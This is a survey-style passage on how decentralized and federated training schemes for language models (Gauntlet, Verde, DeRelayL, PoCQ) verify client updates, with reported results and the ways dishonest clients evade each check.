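Some designs for open networks check the clients' work instead of relying only on agreement. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, presented Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor and pays clients for improving a language model. A validator measures the loss L, or how badly the model predicts a sample of text D, before and after applying a client's update Δ:

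score = L(w, D) − L(w − βΔ, D),

where w is the current model and β sets a small step size. The check needs no labels because the text itself shows which word comes next. Hospitals that train on private scans have no such public source of answers.

A client could earn a good score by copying another client's update, so Gauntlet assigns each client its own portion of the training data in every round. The validator checks whether the update improves predictions more on that portion than on random text. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and multiplies the client's rating by the running average. An exact copy should do no better on the copier's portion than on random text, so the copier's average should be about zero. Since only the sign of the difference counts, a copier might pass by adding a little training on its own portion. Lidin and colleagues simulated a client that used more data and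 one that fell behind, but not one that copied.

Gauntlet also squares the scores before dividing the rewards. If splitting a computer among ten identities gave each a tenth of the score, the ten together would earn only a tenth as much as one client using the whole computer. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can miss harmful updates and that a client can submit a bad update before its rating falls. They limit the harm from a single bad update by scaling all updates to the same size.

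In a live run of 20,000 rounds, anonymous clients trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters that came within half a point of a conventionally trained model on three standard tests. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. This is strong evidence that open participation can work at scale when the training data are public. But the verifier's dilemma remains, because validators still have to run the checks, and in the 2025 system the validator with the most stake chose which updates entered the model.

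Another approach is to repeat part of the training. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) identifies judging an update without repeating any training as a difficult problem for blockchains that reward AI work. In 2014, Buterin suggested having one computer do a calculation and others recheck a random 1% of it. Under this scheme, a client that faked 100 steps would escape detection 37% of the time, so the penalty would have to be large.

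Lidin and colleagues discuss two later methods. Proof-of-learning (2021) recomputes some of a client's steps. Verde (2025) uses refereed delegation, in which several parties run the same program and a referee intervenes if their results differ. The referee finds the first step on which the parties disagree by repeatedly halving the range, then reruns only that step. Finding it among 1,000 steps takes about ten comparisons.

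Re-execution can prove that a client carried out the prescribed calculation, but not that its data were any good. Lidin and colleagues object that it also prevents clients from improving on the prescribed method, for example by using more data. For a federation, the main obstacle is privacy, because whoever repeats a training step needs the records the client used.

*DeRelayL* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing finished models instead. A third party publishes test data only after trainers have committed to hashes of their models, so that they cannot tune the models to the test. Encryption lets others run the models without seeing their parameters. The design verifies performance on that test, but the publisher could still show the data to a favoured trainer in advance. Duan and colleagues expect honest participants to reject results they recognise as dishonest.

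*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) checks the size and direction of each update, which requires neither test data nor retraining. Each client first commits to a hash of its update and publishes the size of the change in each layer of the network. Four to six other clients then compare the update with those they already hold. They reject it if at least two of the network's four layers changed by less than 0.1 or more than 2.5 times the median, or if the update points clearly against the median direction. They publish the figures behind their votes, and anyone can recompute the size test.

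Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ with 20 clients on images of colon tissue. With four attackers and non-IID data, it blocked 93% of updates with added noise and 91% of reversed updates, while rejecting very few honest ones. Checking took 125 milliseconds per client per round, compared with 1,530 for a method based on retraining. PoCQ also removed all the dishonest voters when nine of the 20 clients rejected every update they saw. But when ten clients submitted reversed updates, they controlled the median and accuracy fell to 13%.

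It blocked none of the updates from an attack called "a little is enough", which keeps its updates within the normal range. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the median update and 0 means unrelated, the attack's updates scored 0.69 and honest ones scored 0.23. A reward for matching the direction of other clients' updates would therefore have paid the attackers more than the honest clients.

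The checks are also too weak to determine payments. Random noise is almost unrelated to any given direction, so it passes the direction test. A free-rider can also pass the size test by scaling the noise to match the sizes published in the previous round. This noise would earn nothing on average under Correlated Agreement, so a federation could use that mechanism alongside PoCQ.

Neither method would stop a slightly altered copy. PoCQ detected all four clients that submitted exact copies of another client's update, but none of the four that slightly altered the copy. The copies did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, but in a system with payments the copier would be paid for work it had not done. Because clients commit before anyone reveals an update, copying one from the same round requires the other client's help, which an operator with two identities can always provide.
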